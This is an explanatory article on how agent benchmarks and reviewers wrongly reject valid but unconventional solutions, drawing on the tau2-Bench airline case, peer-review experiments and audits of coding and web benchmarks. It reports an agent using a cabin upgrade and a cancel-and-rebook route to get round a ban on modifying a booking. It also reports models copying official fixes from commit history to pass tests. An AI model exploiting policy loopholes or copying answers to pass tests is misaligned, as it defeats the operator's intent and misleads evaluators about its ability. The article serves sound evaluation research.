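# Debiasing the evaluation of novel agent solutions

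## Why a correct but unfamiliar solution can be marked wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a booking system. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and train them on similar tasks. In both cases, a grader decides whether the finished work passes. The grader may be a test, a script, another model or a person. It can wrongly fail an agent that solves the task by a method the task's author never considered. Debiasing the evaluation means changing the grader, or the information it receives, so that valid work done in an unexpected way passes as often as valid work done the usual way. The difficulty is doing this without also passing more incorrect work.

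### An airline booking

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and published an example of such a failure. It came from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer service tasks built largely at the company Sierra. In the airline tasks, the agent plays a service representative who follows a written policy, and a second model plays the customer. In this example, a distressed customer wants to move a flight booked in basic economy. The expected response was a refusal, because under the policy "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." But a few lines later, the policy allows all reservations, including basic economy, to "change cabin without changing the flights". Opus 4.5 first upgraded the cabin, so that the booking was no longer basic economy, and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored the attempt as a failure.

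A script marked the solution wrong without anyone judging the idea. The airline tasks and their main check come from an earlier benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). At the end of a conversation, the script checks whether the reservation database is identical to the one outcome that the task's author wrote down, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Where the author expects a refusal, any change to the booking earns 0. Yao and colleagues knew that this works only if each task has a single possible outcome, so they ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on draft tasks and reworded the customer's instructions until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained. That procedure reveals only the routes that the trial agent happens to take, and a stronger model can find others.

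Anthropic gave two accounts of the episode. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and attributed its failing mark to its being unanticipated. It added that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Anthropic's longer and more technical *System Card* (2025) for the same release is less approving. It treats the manoeuvre as a loophole that "conflicted with the apparent intent" of the policy, and describes a related trick in which the agent cancelled a booking and made a new one on the grounds that this was not a modification. The agent could even downgrade the cabin again once the flights had changed, which suggests that the upgrade was only a means of changing them. When Anthropic reworded the policy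 to say that it meant to rule out every path to a modification, the behaviour disappeared.

The rewording experiment is good evidence that the agent would obey a clear rule, but it doesn't settle what the unclear rule allowed. In the agent's favour, the policy permits each step on its own, and the customer pays the fare difference. However, the policy also bars agents from offering "procedures not provided by the user or available tools", and volunteering a two-step way around a ban at least comes close to breaking that rule. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the same clauses and judged both readings defensible. The words "without changing the flights" may set a condition on cabin changes, or may just mean that a cabin change doesn't require changing the flights.

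Cao also found both readings in the benchmark's own expected answers. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to move a basic economy flight, and the expected answer is to refuse. In another, a customer wants a nonstop flight instead of a connection, and the expected answer is to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. The models Cao tested were no more consistent. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, refused to upgrade and then change the flights in the second task, where this was expected, but attempted it once in the first, where it was penalised.

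Sierra revised the tasks in March 2026, and its *𝜏³-Bench* describes the release as including fixes from Anthropic and from an audit by Amazon. The customer with the emergency now refuses any upgrade, and the customer who wants the nonstop flight now asks for one, but the policy text is unchanged. Cao objects that the tasks now require opposite answers to the same question. This objection is slightly overstated, since the two customers now want different things, but a new task with a customer willing to upgrade would raise the dispute again. Adding one sentence to the policy would settle it, and Cao suggests barring agents from proposing the upgrade as a workaround unless the customer asks.

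Outside opinion was also divided. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the behaviour "munchkining rather than reward hacking". Munchkining is a gaming term for taking every advantage the rules as written allow, and he thought it was fine unless someone had told the agent to follow the spirit of the rules. Three rival models, asked about the case, gave answers that favoured the airline. The questioning was informal, but it suggests that if a model had replaced the script as grader, the mark would have depended on which model was used.

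So the airline solution should have passed if validity depends on the letter of the policy, but not if it depends on the policy's intent. The script would have returned 0 either way.

### What graders look at

Evaluators use a fairly standard vocabulary, much of which appears in Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Each attempt at a task produces an execution trace, which records the agent's steps, tool calls and tool outputs, and an outcome, such as a changed reservation or a repaired program. Graders may look at either. Graders that are scripts or tests cost little to run and give the same answer every time, but Anthropic lists being "brittle to valid variations" among their weaknesses.

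A judge is a person or language model that grades work by reading it. Judges often use a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with points attached. They may also have a reference solution, a single worked answer supplied with the task. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts that solution. This shows little about whether the grader will accept other correct solutions. A test can pass the reference solution and still be overspecified, meaning it requires a detail that the task never stated. In Anthropic's example, the task is to write a script, with no instructions on where to save it, but the tests look in only one location.

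Unfamiliar work can fail for two different reasons. A script fails it when the script's author left its outcome off the list of acceptable ones. A judge works without such a list and may mistake a departure from the reference solution, or from what the judge has usually seen, for an error. Because the causes differ, rewriting a script does not change how a judge treats unfamiliar work.

### Two errors and a definition of the bias

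A grader's verdict and the real validity of a solution can combine in four ways.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is valid** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Solution is invalid** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Many researchers call a false rejection a "false negative" and a false acceptance a "false positive". The airline script can produce both. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could return a customer's purchase without asking for confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still earn full reward because the final database matches.

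The false rejection rate is the share of valid solutions that the grader rejects. People can easily confuse it with the share of rejected solutions that are valid, which has a different denominator and can move in the opposite direction. Finding out how common false rejections are in practice requires auditing whole benchmarks rather than one disputed booking.

An unconventional solution is one whose method differs from the one that the task's author, the reference solution or most solvers would use. It may be valid or not. The bias at issue is a difference between two false rejection rates:

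P(rejected | valid, unconventional) − P(rejected | valid, conventional)

If a grader rejects 30% of valid unconventional solutions and 5% of valid conventional ones, its bias is 25 percentage points. A grader that rejects 30% of both is poor but has no bias in this sense. The same is true of a grader that accepts everything, so a fall in bias means little without a measure of false acceptances. The difference in rejection rates counts as bias whatever its cause. For example, a grader might reject valid unconventional solutions more often because they are longer or harder to follow.

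### When suspicion is reasonable

Unconventional solutions may be wrong more often than conventional ones, since many look odd because the agent misunderstood the task. If so, even a fair grader would reject them more often. Suppose, for example, that agents submit 1,000 solutions, and the grader rejects 10% of the valid ones and 90% of the invalid ones, regardless of method.

| | Conventional | Unconventional |
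|---|---|---|
| Solutions submitted | 800 | 200 |
| Valid | 720 | 100 |
| Invalid | 80 | 100 |
| Valid but rejected | 72 | 10 |
| Invalid and rejected | 72 | 90 |
| Total rejected | 144 (18%) | 100 (50%) |

The grader rejects half of the unconventional solutions and less than a fifth of the conventional ones, but its bias is zero because its false rejection rate, the share of valid solutions it rejects, is 10% for both groups. Rejections of unconventional solutions even look more reliable. By Bayes' rule, a rejected unconventional solution has a 10% chance of being valid (10 out of 100), compared with 50% for a rejected conventional one (72 out of 144).

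The rejection totals can stay the same while the number of valid solutions changes. If 180 of the 200 unconventional solutions are valid, and the grader's 100 rejections fall on 18 invalid solutions and 82 valid ones, the false rejection rate for unconventional work is 82 out of 180, or about 46%, and the bias is about 36 points. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not distinguish this case from the previous one. Measuring the bias requires knowing which solutions are valid from a source other than the grader, preferably one that does not share the grader's expectations, such as a sound test of the result or a proof. The airline task had no such source, because the policy itself was in doubt.

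Reasonable suspicion can still produce the bias once a judge acts on it. Using the proportions in the table, suppose the judge notices a doubtful step of a kind three times as common in invalid work as in valid work. The probability that the solution is valid falls from 90% to 75% if it is conventional, and from 50% to 25% if it is unconventional. A judge who passes any solution that is more likely valid than not will pass the conventional one and fail the unconventional one on identical evidence. Both estimates are correct, yet every valid unconventional solution with such a step fails while its conventional counterpart passes. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Stronger evidence reduces the bias. A test result a hundred times as likely from valid work as from invalid work would raise both starting probabilities to about 99% or higher, so the judge's initial suspicion would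 hardly matter.

### Why the error costs more in training

A false rejection makes a benchmark score too low, but the trace survives, and someone can re-examine it or repair the task. On Anthropic's corrected version of the airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% instead of 70.1%, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 70% to 77.4%. A tie between the two models became a gap of about ten points. Not all of the gain can be attributed to unfamiliar solutions, because the corrections fixed several faults in the set-up and grading besides the loopholes, and Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models.

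In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that works by trial and reward, the agent attempts a task many times, the grader hands out rewards, and the training algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A valid method that the grader rejects earns nothing, so the agent uses it less. Consider an agent with two methods that always work, one conventional and one not, a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a simplified learning rule under which each update multiplies the odds of using the unconventional method by

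e^(−η × bias)

where η is the step size. The exponent contains the bias because the bias is exactly the gap in average reward between the two methods. With a bias of 25 points and η at 0.4, the odds shrink by about a tenth at each update. An agent that started out using the unconventional method in 20% of its attempts uses it in roughly 1% after 30 updates. Under the same rule, a grader that rejected 30% of both methods would leave the balance between them alone. Real training algorithms are messier, but the direction is the same, and there is a further cost: once the agent stops trying the method, it produces no more traces in which anyone could discover the grader's mistake.

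Accepting a wrong solution also does harm here. If the cabin upgrade really undermined the airline's policy, rewarding it would teach an agent to look for loopholes.

### The proposed remedies

Researchers and benchmark builders have proposed five remedies, all of which assume that somebody can say what a valid solution is. (The airline policy needed a clearer sentence before any of them could help.)

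- A rubric can score the correctness of the result apart from the conventionality of the method, so that a judge's doubts about the method do not lower the mark for the result.
- A blind panel combines the verdicts of several judges by a stated rule, such as a majority vote, while hiding from them who produced the work and how the others voted.
- Evaluators can give a judge test results or the execution trace, so that it has evidence of what the solution did and need not rely on how familiar the solution looks.
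- A novelty bonus adds training reward for a correct solution unlike the others produced for the same task, although it inherits the errors of whatever grader decides that the solution is correct.
- With a calibration set of unconventional solutions already known to be valid, evaluators can measure how many a judge wrongly rejects and then adjust the judge or its verdicts.

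## Field experiments with human reviewers: blinding and ways of combining scores

Blind panels are common in scientific peer review, where researchers score one another's grant proposals and papers. Several teams have run randomised experiments in real peer reviews, with money or conference places at stake. Their results are relevant to two parts of the blind-panel remedy: hiding names and the rule for combining scores into one decision.

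### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

A medical school in the United States invited short proposals for research on an endocrine (hormone) disease and let a research team redesign the review. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) had 142 of the school's faculty each score 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150 for likely impact, on a scale from 1 to 10. This produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. The twelve winners each received $2,500 and better odds in a second round worth $1 million.

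To measure novelty, the team hired a librarian to label each proposal with terms from the vocabulary that PubMed uses to index medical articles. The team then calculated what share of the possible pairs of terms in each proposal had never appeared together in PubMed's roughly 22 million records. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 13 of them are new, its novelty is about 20%. The real proposals ranged from 0 to 47%. This measure detects unusual combinations of subjects and methods, whether or not they make sense, but it misses new ideas whose terms have already appeared together.

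In the 2012 working paper, reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty (11 percentage points) lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points. A drop of that size would move a proposal down 6.8 places out of 150 on average, or about 4.5 percentile points. This effect is modest, but it would have moved eight of the top ten proposals down at least one place. Reviewers scored novel proposals lower even though the competition had openly encouraged "out of the box" ideas, which gave them some reason to think that novelty was welcome.

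The published version, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), ranked the proposals by novelty and found a less uniform pattern. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. The penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth, which scored lower than moderately novel proposals. Reviewers also scored the proposals closest to their own expertise about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because the team assigned reviewers at random, it could treat closeness as the cause of those lower scores. Novelty can't be assigned at random, so the novelty result depends on statistical adjustments for factors such as subject, length and the applicant's publication record.

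### Why reviewers might mark novel proposals down

Boudreau and colleagues found no evidence that reviewers were hardest on novel proposals close to their own research, as they should be if they were protecting it from work that might compete for money and attention. Reviewers who had published on the disease treated novelty much as the others did.

The spread of scores was about the same at every level of novelty. This counts against another possibility, that novel proposals are harder to read, which would make scores less reliable without lowering them. If that were so, reviewers should have disagreed more about novel proposals.

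Doubts about whether the work could be done explain only part of the penalty. Reviewers rated feasibility separately, and accounting for those ratings shrank the penalty by 23%.

Boudreau and colleagues favour limited understanding as the main reason reviewers penalise novelty. On this account, experts interpret an unfamiliar idea using knowledge of familiar ones, and so misread it in a consistent direction. The support is mostly indirect, because it comes from tests that weakened the rival explanations. A more specific clue is that reviewers with the most publications penalised novelty more heavily than others did, but slightly less so when the proposal was close to their own field, where they were best placed to understand it.

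The penalty may have been justified, because the most novel proposals may really have been worse bets. Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they argue that if scores tracked true quality, the riskier proposals should have drawn more varied scores. This objection is not very strong, because reviewers who all correctly expect a risky proposal to fail will give it similar scores. Nobody can separate bias from reasonable suspicion here without knowing which proposals would have worked.

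### Evidence against a general penalty

In the same data, the novelty penalty nearly disappears without statistical adjustments. In the published version, the gap between the least and most novel proposals is 2.67 points when fully adjusted, but only 0.25 points when unadjusted (standard error 0.20), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The raw correlation between novelty and score is −0.03, so an administrator looking through the score sheets would have seen no disadvantage for novel work.

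The adjusted figure is closer to the penalty for novelty itself because it compares proposals that are alike in other ways. For example, proposals with more index terms tended to score higher and also to contain more new pairs, which hides some of the penalty in the raw numbers. However, the adjusted estimate uses only the 689 scores for which the team had full records on the applicant. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments.

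The working paper, which used the share of new pairs itself instead of a ranking, did find a penalty of about 0.17 points per standard deviation across all 2,130 scores before adjustment. The share gives extra weight to the few extremely novel proposals, so this result is consistent with a penalty that falls mainly on them. Together, the two versions provide good evidence of a small penalty on very unusual proposals, but much weaker evidence of a large penalty on novelty in general.

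### What hiding names does

Blinding did not prevent the penalty in the grant competition, where no reviewer saw the authors' names. Blinding is meant to keep reviewers from favouring or marking down certain authors, which is a different problem.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) tested blinding on 530 submissions to an academic conference. Each submission went to at least three reviewers who saw the authors' names (single-blind review) and at least three who did not (double-blind review). When reviewers could see names, they favoured senior co-authors and first authors who were PhD students or research scientists, and they rated Asian first authors lower than White ones. Male first authors had a slight advantage under both systems, and it was somewhat larger when names were hidden.

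The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. Much of the disagreement was noise, since reviewers differed widely whether or not they saw names. Ratings from both systems predicted later publication about equally well, but neither predicted the quality of the accepted talks. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports Pleskac's suggestion to draw lots among the best-rated submissions, partly to let in ideas that reviewers would otherwise miss. Such a lottery would help an unusual paper only if reviewers had already rated it highly enough to enter the draw.

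*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports a second conference experiment, with more encouraging results for blinding. Each of 657 neuroscience submissions went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Hiding names cut the scoring gap between students and other authors by more than 60% and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%, but had no significant effect on gender gaps. Five years later, the papers that blind reviewers would have chosen had done about as well in citations and publication as those the other reviewers would have chosen.

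These gains go to unfamiliar authors. Blinding removes an author's name but can't hide a paper's novelty, which is in the content that reviewers have to read. Originality was one of the criteria Uchida's reviewers scored, so they could hardly have avoided noticing it. Similarly, hiding which company's model produced a piece of work would stop a judge from favouring a famous developer, but the judge would still notice an odd method.

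### Averaging, conferring and championing

Averaging scores reduces errors that differ between reviewers, but not errors they share. In the grant competition, individual scores varied by about 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. Averaging 14 scores reduces that noise to 1.7 / √14, or about 0.45 points. But if every reviewer takes 0.24 undeserved points off a novel proposal, the average is 0.24 points too low however many reviewers there are. With more than about 50 reviewers, this shared error would be larger than the remaining noise.

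Letting reviewers see one another's scores may worsen bias. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) studied this in two medical grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After reviewers scored a proposal, the review form showed them invented scores attributed to other experts and let them revise their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

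Some of that difference comes from the design, because reviewers who start near the top of the scale can only be shown lower scores. Reviewers with middling first scores could be shown lower or higher ones, and they cut their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. Comparing only reviewers who gave the same first score widens the gap again, to a cut of 0.66 and a rise of 0.50. Lower scores therefore seem to influence reviewers more than higher scores do, but it's hard to say by how much.

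The written comments are consistent with this. Reviewers who had seen lower scores tended to go back to the proposal and find more faults. Those who had seen matching or higher scores were more likely to say they trusted their first judgment. Lane and colleagues separately analyzed 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. In these, 40 scores fell and 14 rose. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

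The revised scores were also closer together, which an organiser might mistake for greater accuracy. Lane and colleagues did not measure how novel or risky the proposals were, so their data do not fully support their title. Still, if unusual proposals have more visible weaknesses, prompting reviewers to look for weaknesses will lower those proposals' scores most. Collecting final scores before reviewers confer avoids this problem and takes no extra resources.

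Another reform keeps the reviewers' scores but combines them differently. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life science research, ranks proposals mainly by their average score. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) asked 313 researchers who had received NIH funding to rank proposals in sets of four, showing them 30 hypothetical review scores for each proposal.

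The researchers cared most about the average score, but they also liked some disagreement among reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in exchange for one extra unit of variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Using this trade-off instead of the plain average would change about 4–6% of funding decisions, or around 10% if it were based on the preferences of researchers closest to the topic. Researchers tolerated less disagreement when budgets were tighter, and when they had to drop a proposal from a set they had chosen, they tended to drop a divisive one.

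Carson and colleagues also found that low and high scores carried roughly equal weight. This seems to contradict Lane and colleagues, but Lane's reviewers were reconsidering their own opinions, while Carson's were choosing between complete sets of other people's scores.

Some foundations go further and give reviewers a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer get a proposal funded even if everyone else objects. The example below compares this champion rule with the alternatives. Five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is best, and only one proposal can be funded.

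| | Divisive proposal | Safe proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 9, 8, 3, 3, 2 | 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Average | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Variance | 8.4 | 0.16 |
| Average + 0.1 × variance | 5.84 | 6.22 |
| At least one 9 | Yes | No |

The safe proposal gets funded if the scores are averaged. It also gets funded under the researchers' own trade-off, although its lead narrows from 1.2 points to about 0.4. If a single score of 9 is enough for funding, the divisive proposal wins.

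Champion rules also let in more bad proposals. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of giving a 9 to an excellent but unusual proposal and a 5% chance of giving one to a bad proposal. Then 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) of the excellent proposals and 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) of the bad ones will have at least one champion. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many bad proposals there are and what it costs to fund one. Carson and colleagues measured researchers' preferences and did not track how any projects turned out.

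The variance bonus and the golden ticket help novel work only when reviewers disagree about it, and reviewers in the medical school competition disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. If reviewers all mark an unusual idea down by a similar amount, it gets no extra credit for variance and is less likely to receive a 9.

### From proposals to finished work

Grant reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work. An agent usually submits finished work, which judges can often test, for example by running a repaired program or using a computer to check a formal proof. The size of the penalty in the grant competition is therefore a poor guide to how judges would treat an agent's work when they can see that it succeeded. It is more relevant when an agent produces a research plan or a policy recommendation, which nobody can test on the spot.

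The limit on averaging carries over to language models more directly, since it depends only on judges making the same mistake. If every model on a panel misreads the same unfamiliar method, averaging their scores does not remove the error.

Champion rules are also much less risky when the work can be checked. A grant agency that backs a lone enthusiast has to pay for the research to find out whether that reviewer was right. With an agent's solution, one favourable verdict can lead to a closer check instead of an automatic pass. If there are 100 excellent unusual solutions and 100 bad ones, with the same chances of finding a champion as before, the rule sends 83 of the excellent solutions and 23 of the bad ones for checking. If the check is right 95% of the time, whatever the judges thought, about 79 of the excellent solutions and one of the bad ones pass.

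## Audits of agent benchmarks: how often valid work is rejected

Sending unusual work for a closer check helps only if the check accepts valid work. For most agents, the check is a benchmark's script or test suite. In 2026, several teams audited these graders by rereading failed runs or inspecting the tests to find out how often a failing mark was wrong.

### Failed runs on web and desktop tasks

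Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They sampled these runs from published execution traces, which included the agents' reasoning and actions, along with screenshots.

Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, read all 150 traces separately. They labelled each run a genuine failure, a false rejection, a broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs: all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and a random 30 on which they agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. Their label was final where they agreed, and a majority vote decided the rest. The remaining 46 runs kept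 the label both models had given.

The audit found 16 false rejections, or 10.7% of the failures (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 16.6%), and seven broken tasks, or 4.7%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failed runs audited | False rejections | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies of shops, forums and similar sites | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 |
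| VisualWebArena | Websites, with visual clues | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Questions answered from the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | Office work in ServiceNow software | 24 | 0 | 0 |

WorkArena's scripts look up particular records and fields, which leaves little room for two right answers. WebArena often compares the agent's written answer with an expected string. In one run, it failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. These rates are rough because each benchmark had only about two dozen runs. Five out of 23 is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 42%, and none out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

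The reviewers often disagreed. The two human groups gave the same verdict on 86% of the 104 shared runs, and the share of failing marks that a reviewer thought wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one human group. Those runs include every case on which the models disagreed, so the spread is wider than it would be on ordinary runs. The grant reviewers moved toward other experts' scores when they saw them, and blinding at least kept the groups here from doing the same with each other's labels.

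Dong's overall figure of 10.7% is the share of rejected runs that were valid. The false rejection rate, which is the share of valid runs that were rejected, can be much higher. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review every failed run by GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks, under four set-ups. In one set-up the script passed 43 runs and failed 122, and the reviewers judged 14 of the failures to be successes. So 11.5% of the rejected runs were valid (14 out of 122), which is close to Dong's figure. But if every run the script passed was valid, it rejected 24.6% of the valid runs (14 out of 57). Under the same assumption, the false rejection rate ranged from 15.5% to 24.6% across the four set-ups.

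*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked that assumption on a corrected version of OSWorld. Its reviewers examined every Claude Sonnet 4.5 run that the scripts had passed and found no false acceptances. Among the runs that the scripts had failed, two annotators agreed on 34 false rejections. The agent passed 55.9% of its tasks, so if it attempted all 369 in OSWorld, the scripts rejected about 14% of its valid solutions. The paper proposes a model judge to replace such scripts, so finding fault with them supports its case, but the script's verdict stood whenever the two annotators disagreed.

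### A function name that the task never gave

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report or feature request and the code from before the project's developers addressed the issue. Hidden tests then grade the agent's changes to the code (its patch). Some of these tests come from the developers' fix, and others check that the patch has broken nothing else. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, partly to remove unfair tests.

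OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the benchmark still contained many unfair tests. The company re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5% of the 138), the tests were "narrow", meaning they enforced implementation details. In 26 (18.8%), they were "wide", meaning they checked features the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

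OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, Python's annotations for the kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for a class with an argument `a` marked as a string.

The developer who fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation` and wrote tests that begin by importing it by name. The user's request doesn't mention that name, and an agent doesn't need it. The agent can give its own function another name or add the code to an existing one, and the diagram will still come out right. But importing `get_annotation` then causes an error before any test in the file runs, so the patch fails even though no test has checked the diagram.

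Wide tests also reject correct work, because they check for changes the task doesn't describe. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' change fixed three bugs in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Agents often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Any patch that does only what the task asks will fail, whatever method it uses.

An agent can pass both kinds of test if it remembers the developers' fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. On such tasks, an agent that has memorised the official solution has an advantage over one that works out its own.

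### Overly strict tests and three other defects

OpenAI's February post recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer programming tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two reviews then checked the flagged tasks. In one, agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

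"Broken" covers four defects, which affect valid work in different ways.

| Defect | Result |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (the "narrow" tests of February) | Correct patches fail if they are built differently from the developers' fix |
| Underspecified prompt (the "wide" tests of February) | Patches that do everything the task asks fail on requirements it left out |
| Misleading prompt | Patches that follow the instructions fail |
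| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt that asks for a single space when the hidden test expects two.

Of the four defects, only overly strict tests penalise a patch for how it is built. Underspecified and misleading prompts cause both conventional and unconventional patches to fail, and low-coverage tests accept patches that should fail. The 30% figure therefore overestimates how many tasks penalise unfamiliar solutions. Overly strict tests may still account for much of it. *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a post by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software engineering, describes such tests as the most common defect in OpenAI's audit.

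Models can pass some broken tasks. The review by agents flagged low-coverage tests in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, so the other three defects affected at most about 23%. If no patch could pass those tasks, scores could not exceed about 77%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. Some models must have guessed, remembered or found the hidden requirements. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June after catching models copying the official fix from a project's commit history.

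*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks. Unlike OpenAI's audit, it found that the most common fault in the tests was leniency. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The difference between the audits may be partly due to how they selected tasks. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which point towards strict tests, while a random sample also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

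The same post says that each SWE-Bench Pro task has a "requirements" section, meant to keep strict tests from being unfair, which lists details of the reference solution that the tests may depend on. Such a section would have solved the Pylint problem by telling agents the name `get_annotation`. But according to the post, these sections often list far more than the tests need. An agent that follows them will build something close to the reference, which leaves little room for an unconventional solution.

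### Tests that check only behaviour

A test could instead check the program's behavior, regardless of how the code is built. For the Pylint task, it would run pyreverse on the user's example and check that the diagram contains `a : String`. The agent could then name and arrange its functions in any way. The task would still have to specify anything the test relied on, such as the command to run and the output format.

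The startup Datacurve used this approach in DeepSWE, a benchmark it released in May 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the benchmark has 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects, and that each task has a handwritten test of observable behaviour. Because Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, its tests were not originally written to check one developer's fix.

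VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's comparison of the tests in its own benchmark, DeepSWE, with those in SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A model judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem. By the judge's verdicts, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, while DeepSWE's rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones.

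These error rates cover both valid work rejected and invalid work accepted, so they are more useful than a count of mistaken failures. However, Datacurve built one of the two benchmarks and had an obvious interest in the result. The 900 attempts also give less information than 900 independent attempts would, because each figure comes from only 30 tasks and one strict test can reject every correct patch for its task.

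Using a model judge as the standard is the larger worry, because a judge that scores failing patches too highly makes correct rejections look like false ones. Faros AI tested its own judge, which reads patches without running them, on about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. It found 152 patches that had failed the tests but scored above the average for passing patches, and had a model classify each one. The model classified only 23% as valid solutions with a different design. It classified another 47% as near misses with a real fault, such as a broken import, and 21% as broken or unfinished work that the judge should have scored lower.

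If Datacurve's judge was as lenient, 24% is much too high. The DeepSWE result is some evidence that it wasn't, because a judge that habitually overrated failing patches should have disagreed with DeepSWE's tests too, and Datacurve's rarely did. However, failures on DeepSWE may have been more obvious. SWE-Bench Pro probably still rejects far more correct work than DeepSWE, though the exact rate is uncertain.

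In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all 113 reference solutions against the tests for their own tasks, and four failed. Kim could not tell whether the cause was bad tasks, unreliable tests or later changes in the software. If the tasks are at fault, correct patches by agents probably fail on them too. A random draw of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, so Datacurve's 1.1% may be slightly low.

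### Hard tasks, failed runs and different denominators

The highest figure in these audits, 59.4%, comes from tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests can make a strong model fail, so the sample was bound to contain a large share of them. If the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had no faults, the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark would be 16.4%, and the share with narrow tests would be 9.8%. The true shares are probably higher, but the audit can't show by how much.

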